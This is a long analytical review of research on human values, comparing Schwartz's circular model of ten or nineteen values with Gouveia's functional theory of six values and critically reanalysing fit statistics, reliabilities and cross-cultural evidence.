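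The researchers compared each map with the positions of the four higher-order values, so the fit scores provide little evidence about the exact order of the ten individual values. They do show that the broad circle is not just a by-product of how people fill in importance ratings. The 152 people who arranged values on a screen also completed the SVS, and their two maps matched at 0.74.

This agreement has two possible explanations. Perhaps people see wealth and social justice as dissimilar because they have felt the conflict between them. Or perhaps people rate words alike when they mean similar things, and the circle reflects the meanings of words more than people's motives. Pakizeh and colleagues had earlier found only a modest correlation, −0.26, between how similar people thought two values were and how differently they rated their importance, so meaning alone doesn't explain the ratings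 well. But an order among meanings could be enough to produce a circle, which matters if a language model produces one.

### Neighbours that merge

The best-known difficulty came from the European Social Survey, where Eldad Davidov and his colleagues used factor analysis on the 21-item PVQ and could separate only hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security. The other six values merged into three pairs: power with achievement, tradition with conformity, and benevolence with universalism. Some estimated correlations between values were close to 1, and some were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation and a sign that the model is wrong.

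Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?*, blamed the questionnaire. Schwartz had chosen varied items to cover each value broadly, so some items had more in common with a neighbouring value than with their own. *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* (Knoppen and Saris, 2009) tested this explanation on the longer, 40-item PVQ, using two samples of German students (395 and 321 people). In the first sample, the ten-value model fit poorly (CFI = 0.83).

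Part of the problem was that the three power items did not fit together well. One portrays a person who wants to be rich, and the other two portray a person who likes to be in charge. In both samples, the item about being rich correlated at only about 0.25 with the other two, but at around 0.4 with the achievement items. The universalism items split into two groups, one about social equality and one about protecting nature. Two of the security items, about avoiding danger and keeping things clean, fitted conformity better than security.

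Knoppen and Saris proposed 15 narrower values, in the same circular order, and dropped seven items. The narrower values also predicted behaviour better. For example, students' scores for protecting nature correlated more strongly with each of ten environmentally friendly behaviours than their scores for universalism as a whole did.

Schwartz largely accepted this diagnosis. He discussed the results with Knoppen and Saris and joined them as co-author of a revised version in 2013. His 19 values include several of their proposals, such as humility and the split between freedom of thought and freedom of action. *Applying the refined values theory to past data* (2013) found some of the narrower values in old answers to the 40-item PVQ from 7,352 people in 13 countries.

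So the merging counts against the original ten scales, but not against the continuum if only neighbouring values merge. The German study can't show whether only neighbours merge, because after the full model failed, Knoppen and Saris tested each value only with the values on either side of it. Those tests could not have detected that an item belonged with a value on the far side of the circle. The maps are better evidence because they compare all the items at once, and in most samples the stray items were still close to the value they were meant to measure.

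### Countries where the circle is flatter

In the 1994 data, the order was closer to the prediction in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America. But every region included some very close matches, and the Chinese samples alone ranged from 1.5 to 6 moves, so a sample's country is only a rough guide to how well it fits.

Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz saw a similar difference within Europe in 2011, and concluded that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". Strack and Dobewall, in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, objected to the word "somewhat". They analysed 98 samples from 33 countries, taken from the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2008, and concluded that values in the less developed countries form an ellipse, which means that one contrast between values separates people less than the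 other does. Charalampi, in *Investigating the Structure of Schwartz's Values Scale*, got a worse result with Greek answers from 2010, finding only two reliable scales, one for openness to change and one for self-enhancement.

Defenders of the circle usually reply that the questionnaires work less well in these places. The 1994 article attributes to statistical error about two-thirds of the cases in which an item appeared in a neighbouring region instead of its own. Education may matter too. When Coelho and colleagues asked people to arrange values on a screen, more educated people's arrangements were closer to Schwartz's circle (a correlation of 0.28). In less developed countries, the PVQ also reproduces the circle better than the more abstract SVS does.

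These replies explain a blurred order better than they explain an ellipse. Random error should weaken both contrasts by about the same amount. If one contrast shrinks much more than the other, either people in those countries use the rating scale differently or they really find some values easier to combine. The 21-item PVQ, with about two items per value, isn't precise enough to show which explanation is right.

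### Does the circle hold within one person?

Schwartz explains the circle by conflicts that individuals face, but most of the evidence compares people with each other, and a pattern across people may not hold within one person. For example, people who exercise a lot have lower resting heart rates than people who don't, yet exercising temporarily raises a person's heart rate. Coelho and colleagues suggest that achievement and benevolence might go together for family doctors, because they need both to do their job well.

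We can test the circle within one person by checking whether their priorities rise and fall smoothly around it. If we space the ten values evenly and fit the best possible cosine wave to the centred scores of Farida, the trainee lawyer, the wave peaks at self-direction and accounts for 82% of the variation in her scores. A wave fitted to ten random scores would account for about 22% on average, because the wave has two adjustable quantities, its height and the position of its peak, and centred scores can vary in nine independent ways. Farida's scores fit the wave well but not perfectly. For security, the wave predicts about −1.4, and she scored −0.5.

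Real profiles also tend to follow the circle. Gollan and Witte found this pattern within individuals across 17 European countries in 2014, and Borg, Bardi and Schwartz found it with both the SVS and the PVQ in countries including the UK, the US and Iran. But there are many exceptions. Coelho and colleagues tested each of their 152 screen arrangements separately and found that 90 (59%) matched Schwartz's circle better than chance, a share they describe as similar to that in earlier studies of importance ratings. In Gollan and Witte's data, the people who fitted the circle badly were mostly younger and gave priority to values that others considered less important.

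*Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* supports the circle in a different way, by applying a method called unfolding to Swiss and British data. Unfolding puts people and values on the same map and places each person nearest to the values they rank highest. The ten values again formed a circle. But unfolding fits one map to everybody, so the map can look good even if it describes some people badly.

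Averages have the same weakness. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) argue that a country's average scores are a poor guide to which values its people can combine. They recommend counting how many people have each kind of value profile. If half a country puts tradition first and the other half puts stimulation first, the averages will suggest that people care moderately about both, even though there may be nobody who does.

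We therefore can't safely infer the rest of someone's value profile from the one or two values they rank highest. Even a perfect wave would come from one questionnaire on one day, so it couldn't show that pursuing achievement crowds out benevolence. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether one falls as the other rises.

### Starting from the dictionary

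Most of these questionnaires used items that Schwartz had selected, and for the SVS he preferred items with a clear motivational goal. That choice might partly explain why the maps are neat. Researchers who take the lexical approach instead collect a language's words for values, ask people to rate them and look for groups among the words.

In 2016, Boele De Raad and his colleagues used this approach to compare the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. They argued that Schwartz's fixed framework can't capture what is specific to a culture, and that it overrepresents security and underrepresents aesthetic values. They had also found circles in their Dutch and Spanish data, but these differed from Schwartz's.

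Schwartz (2017), in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*, rejected most of this. He was surprised that security was missing from their results, since people quickly put safety first when they feel threatened. He also noted that when he invited researchers in 20 countries to add any values the SVS lacked, none asked for an aesthetic one. The absence of such requests is weaker evidence than he suggests, because psychologists' suggestions are a poor substitute for a systematic search of a language.

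Another of his arguments is even weaker. He checked the new components by comparing their ranking of the three countries with the ranking from older measures, and found perfect agreement for two of the five. Three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated measures would agree perfectly one time in six.

Schwartz's main reply is that his theory predicts how the values in any language will be arranged around the circle, based on the motives behind them. He never meant it to be a list of value words. He could point to Borg, Dobewall and Aavik, who found the circle in answers to an Estonian questionnaire based on lexical research. This is useful evidence because nobody had picked the questionnaire's items to fit his theory.

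De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017), in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, answered each of Schwartz's points and compared how well the two approaches cover the domain of values. The lexical researchers' case is strongest on coverage, because a dictionary search can show that the ten values leave something out even if their order is right. Schwartz concedes that his scheme almost entirely omits the aesthetic domain.

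The disagreement about order is more serious for the theory. Schwartz suggested that the Dutch and Spanish circles might differ from his because the studies used different methods and items. He added that values probably lie on a sphere, which would look like somewhat different circles from different angles. He may be right, but if any unexpected order can count as another view of the sphere, the circle no longer predicts much. To test the idea, he would have to say in advance what the third dimension is and which values it separates.

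## How does the functional theory derive its six values, and do the data fit them?

Schwartz treats the exact number of values as a matter of convenience, because he thinks motives blend into one another around the circle. The functional theory derives its number, six, from its premises. Valdiney Gouveia, a Brazilian psychologist, began developing the theory as a doctoral student in Madrid in the 1990s. His former student Vilar writes in *A cross-cultural investigation of the Functional Theory of Human Values* (2020) that Gouveia wanted to derive a list of values from what values do for people, instead of inferring one from their answers to a questionnaire.

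### From two functions to six values

Gouveia takes two functions of values from earlier research, guiding people's actions and expressing their needs. *Guiding Actions and Expressing Needs* (Gouveia, Milfont and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account in English of what follows from these functions.

The first function gives three kinds of goal. Rokeach had separated personal values, such as an exciting life, from social values, such as true friendship. Gouveia keeps both kinds and adds central goals, because earlier studies had found that some values, including health, knowledge and maturity, were not clearly personal or social.

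The second function covers two kinds of need. Survival needs, such as food, safety and control, are most pressing when people see life as a source of threats. Thriving needs, such as knowledge and stimulation, become more important when people feel secure and see life as a source of opportunities. This contrast draws on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's distinction between deficiency and growth needs, and on Inglehart's division between materialist and postmaterialist values.

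The functional theory derives six basic values by pairing each of three kinds of goal with each of two kinds of need. Gouveia and his colleagues then chose three marker values to represent each basic value.

| Basic value | Goal | Need | Marker values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | Personal | Thriving | Emotion (challenge and adventure); pleasure (living for the moment); sexuality (sexual relationships and pleasure) |
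| Promotion | Personal | Survival | Power (influencing others, being the boss); prestige (being known and admired); success (reaching one's goals) |
| Suprapersonal | Central | Thriving | Beauty (appreciating art, music and literature); knowledge (discovering new things); maturity (developing all one's capacities) |
| Existence | Central | Survival | Health (looking after one's health); personal stability (an organised and planned life); survival (having water, food and shelter) |
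| Interactive | Social | Thriving | Affectivity (a deep and lasting relationship); belonging (being part of a group); social support (getting help when one needs it) |
| Normative | Social | Survival | Obedience (doing one's duty, respecting parents and superiors); religiosity (believing in God and doing his will); tradition (following the norms of one's society) |

The markers are only examples. People can name a practically unlimited number of values, so Gouveia thinks it makes more sense to settle the dimensions first and then pick values to represent them. Researchers in another culture can pick different markers.

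The Basic Values Survey (BVS) asks people to rate the 18 markers as guiding principles in their lives, from 1 ("completely unimportant") to 7 ("of the utmost importance"). Unlike the SVS, it does not let them say that they oppose a value. This reflects the theory's assumption that human nature is benevolent and all values are therefore positive. Silva, Medeiros and colleagues (2022), in *Teoria Funcionalista dos Valores Humanos*, place this assumption in a "hard core" that researchers cannot test empirically. The core also includes the claim that values are much the same in all times and places and vary only in importance.

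### Why central values are in the middle

Suppose Paulo wants to become head of his department and Marta wants to keep her parish choir going. Both have reason to look after their health, because a long illness would interfere with either goal. Health is a central value in Gouveia's sense because it is compatible with both personal and social goals.

Security in Schwartz's theory is also on the border between personal and social values, but only because it mixes items about the individual with items about society. Gouveia claims that each central value, such as health, is in the middle on its own, without being combined with a more social value.

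Central values are also a reference point for the other four. Existence expresses survival needs most directly, and promotion and normative values serve the same needs less directly. Paulo's promotion would bring him money and status, while the rules that normative people defend keep their group working. Suprapersonal values express thriving needs most directly. Excitement values serve those needs through new experiences for oneself, and interactive values through close relationships. "Central" describes a value's place in the structure, so existence would still be central for someone who rated it low.

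This derivation is tighter than Schwartz's, but it isn't purely deductive. The central goals came from earlier findings, and Gouveia and colleagues say they gave up detail about needs to keep the model simple. Some of the placements are also debatable. Maslow counted belonging as a deficiency need, whereas Gouveia makes it a marker of thriving. Sexuality is also a marker of thriving, although the need behind it is partly physiological. Gouveia and colleagues reply that they classify needs by their ultimate purpose. They argue that promotion values serve to secure concrete and stable living conditions, while excitement values reflect a view of life as a chance to grow. Another psychologist could apply the same rule and classify sexuality differently.

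### What the theory predicts

The theory makes two main predictions about questionnaire answers. The content hypothesis is that the 18 markers form the six groups in the table. The structure hypothesis is that, on a map of the markers, central values lie between personal and social ones, and survival and thriving values fall in separate regions.

Gouveia also predicts how strongly different values should correlate. Vilar explains that values with the same goal should correlate most strongly, followed by values that express the same need, and then by values that share neither. Central values are an exception because they should be compatible with all the others.

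### The study of 5,176 students

Between 2002 and 2004, lecturers in all 27 Brazilian states gave the BVS to 5,176 psychology and education students, 72% of them women. Gouveia and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis to compare the six-group model with four simpler ones. One put all 18 markers in a single group, another divided them by need, and a third divided them by goal. The fourth merged existence and suprapersonal values into one central group, leaving five groups.

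They also calculated the consistent Akaike information criterion (CAIC), which penalises a model for every quantity it has to estimate. Lower figures are better. The article doesn't print the formula, but the standard one is

CAIC = χ² + *q*(1 + ln *N*),

where χ² (chi-square) measures the model's misfit, *q* is the number of estimated quantities and *N* is the number of people.

| Groups of markers | CFI | RMSEA | CAIC as printed | CAIC from the formula |
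|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.079 | 4,828 | 4,828 |
| Two (needs) | 0.82 | 0.079 | 2,308 | 4,794 |
| Three (goals) | 0.88 | 0.060 | 2,983 | 2,983 |
| Five (central values merged) | 0.90 | 0.055 | 2,508 | 2,508 |
| Six | 0.91 | 0.055 | 2,460 | 2,460 |

The CAIC formula reproduces every printed figure except the one for the two-group model. That figure, 2308.44, is the lowest in the column and would make the two-group model the best fit, although Gouveia and colleagues write that the six-group model did best. The two-group model has a chi-square of 4,441 and 37 estimated parameters, which give a CAIC of about 4,794. The chi-square agrees with the printed RMSEA, so the printed CAIC is probably wrong, and correcting it helps the theory.

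The results are good evidence against sorting values by need alone or by goal alone, but much weaker evidence for six values over five. The CFI rises by only 0.01, and both models just reach the usual minimum of 0.90. The six-group model fits significantly better, with a chi-square 96 points lower, but this statistic grows with sample size. If 500 students had produced the same pattern of answers, the difference would have been about 9, short of the 11.1 needed for significance at the 5% level.

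All four rival models are also coarser versions of Gouveia's theory. None of them puts a marker in a different group, so the comparison can't show whether sexuality belongs with survival values or whether a different set of six values would fit better.

Individual markers can fit badly even when the whole model passes. A marker's loading is its correlation with the underlying preference it is supposed to represent. Power had the lowest loading, 0.25, so the preference for promotion explained only about 6% of the differences in how students rated power (0.25 squared). The average loading was 0.46, which corresponds to about 21%.

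### Are three items enough?

The alphas in this study are very low, ranging from 0.34 for promotion to 0.56 for normative values, with an average of 0.43. The usual standard is 0.7.

Gouveia and colleagues defend the scales on three grounds. First, alpha depends heavily on the number of items, and each value has only three. Second, Schwartz reported low alphas even with more items, from 0.39 to 0.64 for tradition. Third, the items are somewhat consistent, because each correlates at 0.28 on average with the rest of its scale. Silva and colleagues add that fixed cut-offs are too strict for short scales, and that a short questionnaire should be judged by several measures of reliability together.

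The first of these arguments can be checked. If a scale becomes *m* times as long and the new items are as good as the old ones, its alpha becomes

*m* × alpha / (1 + (*m* − 1) × alpha).

Tripling the length of an average BVS scale would raise its alpha from 0.43 to 0.69, so the shortness of the scales explains much of the problem. But the model's simplicity doesn't by itself make values quicker to measure well. With nine items per value, the BVS would have 54 items, almost as many as the 56 of the original SVS, and the alpha for promotion would still be only 0.61.

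Low reliability matters a great deal for one person's value profile. A student who scores higher on promotion than on excitement might easily get the opposite result the following week. Low reliability matters less when researchers compare the averages of large groups, because random errors largely cancel out.

### A map with the positions fixed in advance

Gouveia and colleagues tested the structure hypothesis with a confirmatory form of multidimensional scaling. They specified a position for each of the six values and then measured how well the answers fitted that layout, instead of letting the answers determine where each item went.

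| Basic value | Position on the goal axis | Position on the need axis |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Promotion | 1 | −0.5 |
| Suprapersonal | 0 | 1 |
| Existence | 0 | −1 |
| Interactive | −1 | 0.5 |
| Normative | −1 | −0.5 |

These six points form a hexagon. The fit, measured by Tucker's phi, was 0.98, and researchers usually accept values of about 0.90 or higher. Gouveia and colleagues concluded that central values were "clearly located" between personal and social ones, but they had assigned them that position themselves. Silva and colleagues, who used the same positions, openly say that they forced each value into its place. The phi of 0.98 is therefore the only evidence for this layout, and neither team reports the phi for a rival layout.

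Phi is also easier to pass than it looks. For two lists of numbers, *x* and *y*,

phi = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² × Σ*y*²).

In this kind of scaling, phi compares the dissimilarities between items in people's answers with the distances between those items on the map. Unlike a correlation, phi doesn't first subtract the average from each list of numbers, so two lists of positive numbers get a high score even if they are unrelated.

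If the students' answers had no structure, so that every pair of markers was equally dissimilar, placing three markers at each point of the hexagon would still give a phi of 0.90. The real answers fit better than that, but a perfect fit would be only 0.10 higher than this baseline.

The article also reports the correlations between the six values, which are more informative. If the hexagon is right, values further apart on it should correlate less.

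| Distance on the hexagon | Pairs of values | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 1.1 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 1.8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 0.06 |

The average falls at every step in these uncentred scores, which is real support for the layout.

The main exception is existence and suprapersonal values, the pair that makes the theory distinctive. They are two units apart, at opposite ends of the need axis, yet they correlate at 0.36, more strongly than all but two of the other fourteen pairs. Gouveia can reply that these central values are compatible with all the others and with each other. That is consistent with the theory, but then distance on the map can't be interpreted the same way for central values as for the rest.

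The data give mixed support to the idea of a reference point. Existence correlates at 0.21 or more with every other value, as we would expect if it were the base of the system. Suprapersonal values should be the reference point for excitement, but they correlate with excitement at only 0.13, slightly less than with promotion (0.18), which expresses the other kind of need.

Among the four values that aren't central, pairs with the same goal correlate most strongly, at 0.28 and 0.39, as Gouveia predicts. Support is less clear for his second prediction, that pairs sharing only a need correlate more strongly than pairs sharing neither a need nor a goal. The pairs sharing only a need correlate at 0.10 and 0.15, and those sharing neither at −0.05 and 0.16. These students' values seem to group much more clearly by goal than by need.

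### Physicians and a borrowed questionnaire

An earlier study by Gouveia, Milfont and Guerra covered more than 13,000 Brazilian physicians. Gouveia and colleagues report that it supported the theory, with a phi similar to the students' 0.98. Physicians are older than students, so this suggests that the pattern isn't limited to young people, though both groups are highly educated Brazilians.

The same three researchers also tested the theory on answers to Schwartz's PVQ-21 from 23 countries, using some of its portraits as markers for the six values, and reported that both hypotheses held. Gouveia didn't help write the PVQ-21, so this result can't depend on the wording of the BVS. But he and his colleagues chose which portraits represented which value, and some of Schwartz's items, notably those for self-direction, have no obvious place among the six values.

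Gouveia and colleagues also cite an analysis of Rokeach's survey in 344 samples, which they say "clearly replicated the six values". Its title describes it as a replication of *Schwartz's* value orientations. The analysis also compares whole cultures, and a structure found in group averages may not exist among individuals.

### Portugal, Lebanon and the Brazilian interior

Three smaller studies used the BVS itself, and their factor analyses gave sharply different results. Silva and colleagues surveyed 634 students in Petrolina, in the interior of north-eastern Brazil, and got the best result so far, a CFI of 0.97 for six groups. The CFI was 0.96 for five groups and 0.94 for the three kinds of goal. They treated the ratings as ordered categories instead of ordinary numbers, which is reasonable for a seven-point scale but means that their CFIs aren't directly comparable with those from the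 other studies.

In *Functional Theory of Values*, Marques, Silva and colleagues (2016) gave the survey to 815 pupils in Portugal, whose average age was 15. The six-group model had a CFI of only 0.79. They still read the result as support, because the five-group model did slightly worse, at 0.78, and phi was 0.96. The comparison is weak support, though, because all of the models fit poorly.

Their alphas, from 0.70 to 0.76, are much higher than the Brazilian ones, but they are inconsistent with the reported correlations between items. For scales of equal length, alpha should rise with the correlation between items. Yet suprapersonal values have the highest correlation (0.64) and the lowest alpha, while excitement has the lowest correlation (0.40) and shares the highest alpha. The software may have treated the six values as six items of a single scale, which would produce this reversal.

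Marques, Taveira and colleagues (2020), in *Life Values Among Lebanese and Portuguese College Students*, compared 278 students in Beirut with 287 in Portugal. For the Arabic version, they replaced the item on sexuality, a sensitive subject, with one about joining in many activities and enjoying dangerous sports. The theory allows such replacements, and the new item closely resembles the existing item on adventure, which should have made the excitement scale more consistent. But in Lebanon the excitement scale's alpha was only 0.39, and the promotion scale's was 0.22.

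The six-group CFI was 0.76 in Lebanon and 0.84 in Portugal. Marques and colleagues nevertheless concluded that both hypotheses were confirmed and that the structure "may be independent of the culture". Their figures don't justify this, because data from two countries can be similar and still fit the model badly.

### Twenty countries

Vilar ran the largest test of the BVS, an online survey of 21,362 people in 20 countries in September 2015. A polling company recruited participants to match each country's population by age, sex and region, so they were more varied than the students in the other studies. Vilar split the data at random, using one half for the map and the other for factor analysis.

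The map seemed to fit the data in every country, with phi ranging from 0.949 in Japan to 0.984 in Indonesia, although religiosity fitted its position badly. Each country's map also resembled the map for all countries combined, partly because Vilar had fixed the same positions for all of them. He acknowledges that this kind of scaling is quite subjective and can't establish that one value is distinct from another. He notes that two earlier doctoral theses had also found the expected map in several countries but a poor fit in factor analysis.

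The ordinary factor analysis of six groups failed in all 20 countries. Some of the estimated correlations between values were above 1, the same impossible result that Davidov's team had found with Schwartz's ten values. Merging values into three or two broader groups made such results less common but didn't improve the fit.

Vilar then used a more permissive method, a Bayesian version of confirmatory factor analysis. The ordinary version assumes that each marker reflects only one value, so power, for example, has no direct link with normative values. The Bayesian version allows small links where the ordinary version requires exactly zero. Vilar first allowed every marker a weak link to the five other values, mostly between −0.06 and 0.06, but the fit was still unsatisfactory. When he also allowed small correlations between all the markers beyond those the values explain, the data supported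 six values.

He argues that small links are more realistic than exact zeros, which is plausible because few human goals have only one motive. But the change makes the model very flexible. With 18 markers, it allows 90 possible links to other values and 153 possible leftover correlations, while each country's data contain only 171 variances and covariances. The method can still estimate the model because it assumes in advance that these extra quantities are small. Passing the test therefore shows that six values are compatible with the answers, but not that the answers require them.

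Vilar also found that every marker except religiosity relates to its value in the same way in every country. This helps researchers compare how values correlate with other things in different countries.

| Sample | People | CFI, six groups | CFI, five groups | Phi | Alphas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students across Brazil | 5,176 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.34–0.56 |
| Students in Petrolina | 634 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.52–0.68 |
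| School pupils in Portugal | 815 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.70–0.76 (doubtful) |
| Students in Lebanon | 278 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.22–0.51 |
| Students in Portugal | 287 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Adults in 20 countries | 21,362 | No valid solution | Not tested | 0.95–0.98 | 0.57–0.72 (averages) |

Phi barely changes from sample to sample, and it is lowest in the sample with the highest CFI. Because phi is about the same whether the factor analysis succeeds or fails, it can't show whether the theory is right. The CFI better distinguishes good fit from poor fit, and it passes the usual minimum only in Brazil, where Gouveia developed the survey.

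Gouveia is also a co-author of every study in the table except Vilar's, and he supervised Vilar in Brazil. This is common for a young theory and doesn't make the data unreliable. Vilar's work even contains the result most damaging to the theory. But the same choices favour the theory in study after study: fixed positions, simplified rivals and a lenient reading of a low CFI. Researchers without a stake in the six values could test the hexagon against other layouts on the same answers, and let the markers change groups.

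## What divides Schwartz from the functional theorists, and has a direct test settled it?

Schwartz and Gouveia both think that values express motives, separate personal values from social ones, and expect to find the same structure in every culture. They disagree about how many values to name, where the list should come from, whether values conflict, and what lies between the personal and the social. Two studies have compared the models directly. One favoured Schwartz's model and the other Gouveia's, but neither had a design that could settle the disagreement.

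The argument became public in 2014 in the journal *Personality and Individual Differences*. Gouveia, Milfont and Guerra published their study of Brazilian physicians and presented the functional theory as an improvement on the dominant models of values, particularly Schwartz's. Schwartz replied with a three-page comment, *Functional theories of human values* (2014). He called their criticisms "unwarranted", noted where the two theories overlap and what the functional theory lacks, and suggested using ideas from his own theory to improve it. According to Hanel and colleagues, he also argued that the functional theory was not distinct from his. Gouveia, Milfont and Guerra's reply began on the next page, and its title includes the words "From intentional overlook to first acknowledgement". They evidently felt that Schwartz had known about their work and chosen to ignore it.

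Before the exchange, Gouveia (2003) had already listed four ways in which his theory differs from Schwartz's, in *A natureza motivacional dos valores humanos*. His theory has no negative values, starts from a specific theory of needs (Maslow's), leaves out values that researchers rarely use, such as "clean", and doesn't assume that values conflict with one another.

### Is six simpler than a continuum?

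Gouveia considers his theory simpler because it has six values and Schwartz's has 10 or 19. Schwartz also claims simplicity, because his continuum needs only one main assumption, however many values a researcher divides it into.

The two kinds of simplicity lead to different predictions. Gouveia asked 252 people in the Brazilian city of João Pessoa how religious they were. He expected religious people to care more about normative values and less about excitement, and he found correlations of 0.48 and −0.11. The first correlation is partly circular, because religiosity is itself one of the normative markers. He made no prediction for the other four values. On Schwartz's circle, the same two expectations would have implied predictions for all the other values, because the correlations should fall step by step from tradition to stimulation in both directions around the circle. The functional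 theory's hexagon also gives each value a position, so Gouveia could have made similar predictions, but he treated the values one at a time.

The continuum has a weakness of its own, because it allows many different groupings of values. In their 2014 reply, Gouveia, Milfont and Guerra reported finding their six values in answers to Schwartz's own PVQ-21, and they count this as support for the functional theory. But Schwartz can accept the finding, because a continuum can be cut into six pieces as long as each piece contains only neighbours. The functional theory requires six groups and Schwartz's theory permits them, so finding six can't decide between the two.

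Gouveia's theory is also simpler partly because its six values cover less than they used to. His 2003 questionnaire had 24 markers, and the current BVS has 18. The markers dropped were self-direction, privacy, social justice, honesty, social order and stimulation. The names of the groups barely changed, but suprapersonal values lost their only marker about fairness. Gouveia and colleagues still mention equality as an example of a central value, although the BVS no longer has a marker for it.

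### Did the theory or the data come first?

Gouveia also objects that Schwartz chose his values using intuition and data, without a specific theory of needs. He argues that this can miss values such as survival. Having enough to eat and drink is an obvious priority for people who live with scarcity, yet neither Rokeach's questionnaire nor Schwartz's includes it. He similarly criticises Schwartz's ten values for combining individual and collective security, which Schwartz and his colleague Wolfgang Bilsky had recognised as different in 1987. Schwartz did not separate the two until 2012.

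Schwartz presents the order of the circle as a theoretical claim, but his 1992 theory built on earlier findings. He and Bilsky had started with Rokeach's 36 values and found that they fell into seven or eight types. Gouveia accepts that two of Schwartz's three requirements, smooth cooperation and group survival, resemble the preconditions for satisfying needs in his own theory.

Gouveia's derivation has changed too. In 2003 he divided the six values by the kind of social relationship they express. Excitement, suprapersonal and interactive values were "horizontal", because people who hold them treat others as equals. Promotion, existence and normative values were "vertical", because people who hold them see others as having different abilities and circumstances. By 2015, the theory described the first three as expressing thriving needs and the other three as expressing survival needs. Social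 support doesn't fit this new explanation well, because Gouveia derived it from the need for security in 2003, but it is now a marker of thriving.

The six groups stayed the same while the reason given for them changed, so the number six doesn't follow from the theory's premises as strictly as it appears to. Both theories grew out of a mixture of argument and earlier findings, as is normal in psychology. How well they predict new data is therefore a better basis for choosing between them than how far each was derived from argument alone.

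### Do values oppose each other?

Gouveia accepts that two values can relate in opposite ways to a third variable. Religiosity, for instance, correlates positively with normative values and negatively with excitement. But he doesn't think these values conflict in themselves, and he notes that people's ratings of different values are mostly positively correlated.

Schwartz claims only that pursuing one value often gets in the way of another. He pointed out to Steinert that his theory allows two or more values to be equally important to the same person.

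Hanel and colleagues' data allow a check, because their students in Cardiff completed both the PVQ-RR and the BVS. Of the 114 correlations between Schwartz's 19 values and Gouveia's six, only six are negative, all between values on roughly opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Normative values correlate negatively with hedonism and both kinds of self-direction, while excitement correlates negatively with tradition and both kinds of conformity. Of the six, only the correlation between normative values and self-direction of thought (−0.15) is statistically significant.

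These correlations come from raw ratings, which push them all upwards, but they support part of each position. Few people seem to reject one value because they hold another, as Gouveia says, but the pairs that come closest to this are the ones Schwartz considers opposed.

### Are security and universalism mixed or central?

Schwartz has described security and universalism as serving mixed interests, personal and collective. Gouveia objects that security looks mixed only because its items are mixed. The same objection applies to universalism, whose items in the SVS include "wisdom" and "social justice."

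Gouveia holds that his central values, existence and suprapersonal, are by themselves compatible with both personal and social goals. If he is right, they should correlate about equally with personal and social values. The Cardiff data allow a test of this, using Schwartz's questionnaire to measure the personal and social values. In this table, the personal average covers self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power, and the social average covers tradition, conformity, humility, benevolence and universalism. Security and face are left out because they are close to the border between personal and social values.

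| Functional value | Average correlation with Schwartz's personal values | Average correlation with Schwartz's social values |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Promotion | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Existence | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Suprapersonal | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Interactive | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Normative | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Gouveia predicts this pattern, but Schwartz can explain it just as well. He puts security on the border between personal and social values, so existence values should correlate with both. Suprapersonal values include knowledge, which resembles self-direction, and have something in common with universalism. Self-direction and universalism are next to each other on Schwartz's circle, on either side of the border.

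The same data give less support to the idea that security is in the middle because it mixes two things. If it were, personal security should correlate more with personal values, and societal security with social ones. But personal security correlates more with the social values (an average of 0.36 with interactive and normative values) than with the personal ones (0.16 with excitement and promotion). Societal security is more evenly balanced, at 0.30 and 0.25. A sample of a few hundred students is too small for differences of this size to be reliable, but the two kinds of security clearly didn't lean in opposite directions.

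### Translating one model into the other

Gouveia et al. and Hanel et al. largely agree on which values in the two theories correspond. The last column of this table gives the correlations among the Cardiff students, with a separate correlation for each part of a value that Schwartz's 2012 theory splits.

| Schwartz's value | Closest functional value | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | None | – |
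| Stimulation | Excitement | 0.47 |
| Hedonism | Excitement | 0.56 |
| Achievement | Promotion | 0.54 |
| Power | Promotion | 0.59 (dominance), 0.54 (resources) |
| Security | Existence | 0.47 (personal), 0.29 (societal) |
| Tradition | Normative | 0.71 |
| Conformity | Normative | 0.47 (rules), 0.33 (interpersonal) |
| Benevolence | Interactive | 0.42 (caring), 0.37 (dependability) |
| Universalism | Suprapersonal | 0.36 (concern), 0.30 (tolerance), 0.29 (nature) |

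The functional theory's excitement, promotion and normative values correspond well to Schwartz's value types, but its interactive and suprapersonal values don't, since each correlates most highly with achievement (0.44 and 0.37). Suprapersonal values probably corresponded better to universalism in 2003, when they still included social justice.

Self-direction has no counterpart in the functional theory. Gouveia and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that some self-direction items, such as curiosity and independence, describe personality traits rather than values. They cite a study by Roccas, Sagiv, Schwartz and Knafo in which self-direction correlated more strongly with the five main personality traits (0.48) than any other value did.

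This argument is weak. A correlation of 0.48 means that a trait and a value share about 23% of their variation, which leaves most of self-direction unexplained. Independence is also a value if people want it, whether or not they are independent. In 2003 Gouveia himself treated self-direction as a value. He made it a marker of promotion and derived it from freedom, one of the preconditions for satisfying needs. He also wrote that his marker "knowledge" corresponds to items in other questionnaires such as "curious" and "creative". Knowledge is still in the BVS, so he hasn't applied the objection to curiosity consistently.

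In the Cardiff data, the two kinds of self-direction correlate most strongly with suprapersonal values, at 0.32 and 0.33, and almost as strongly with existence and excitement. Replacing Schwartz's model with Gouveia's would therefore lose some information about how much people want to make their own decisions, because none of Gouveia's six scores captures it well.

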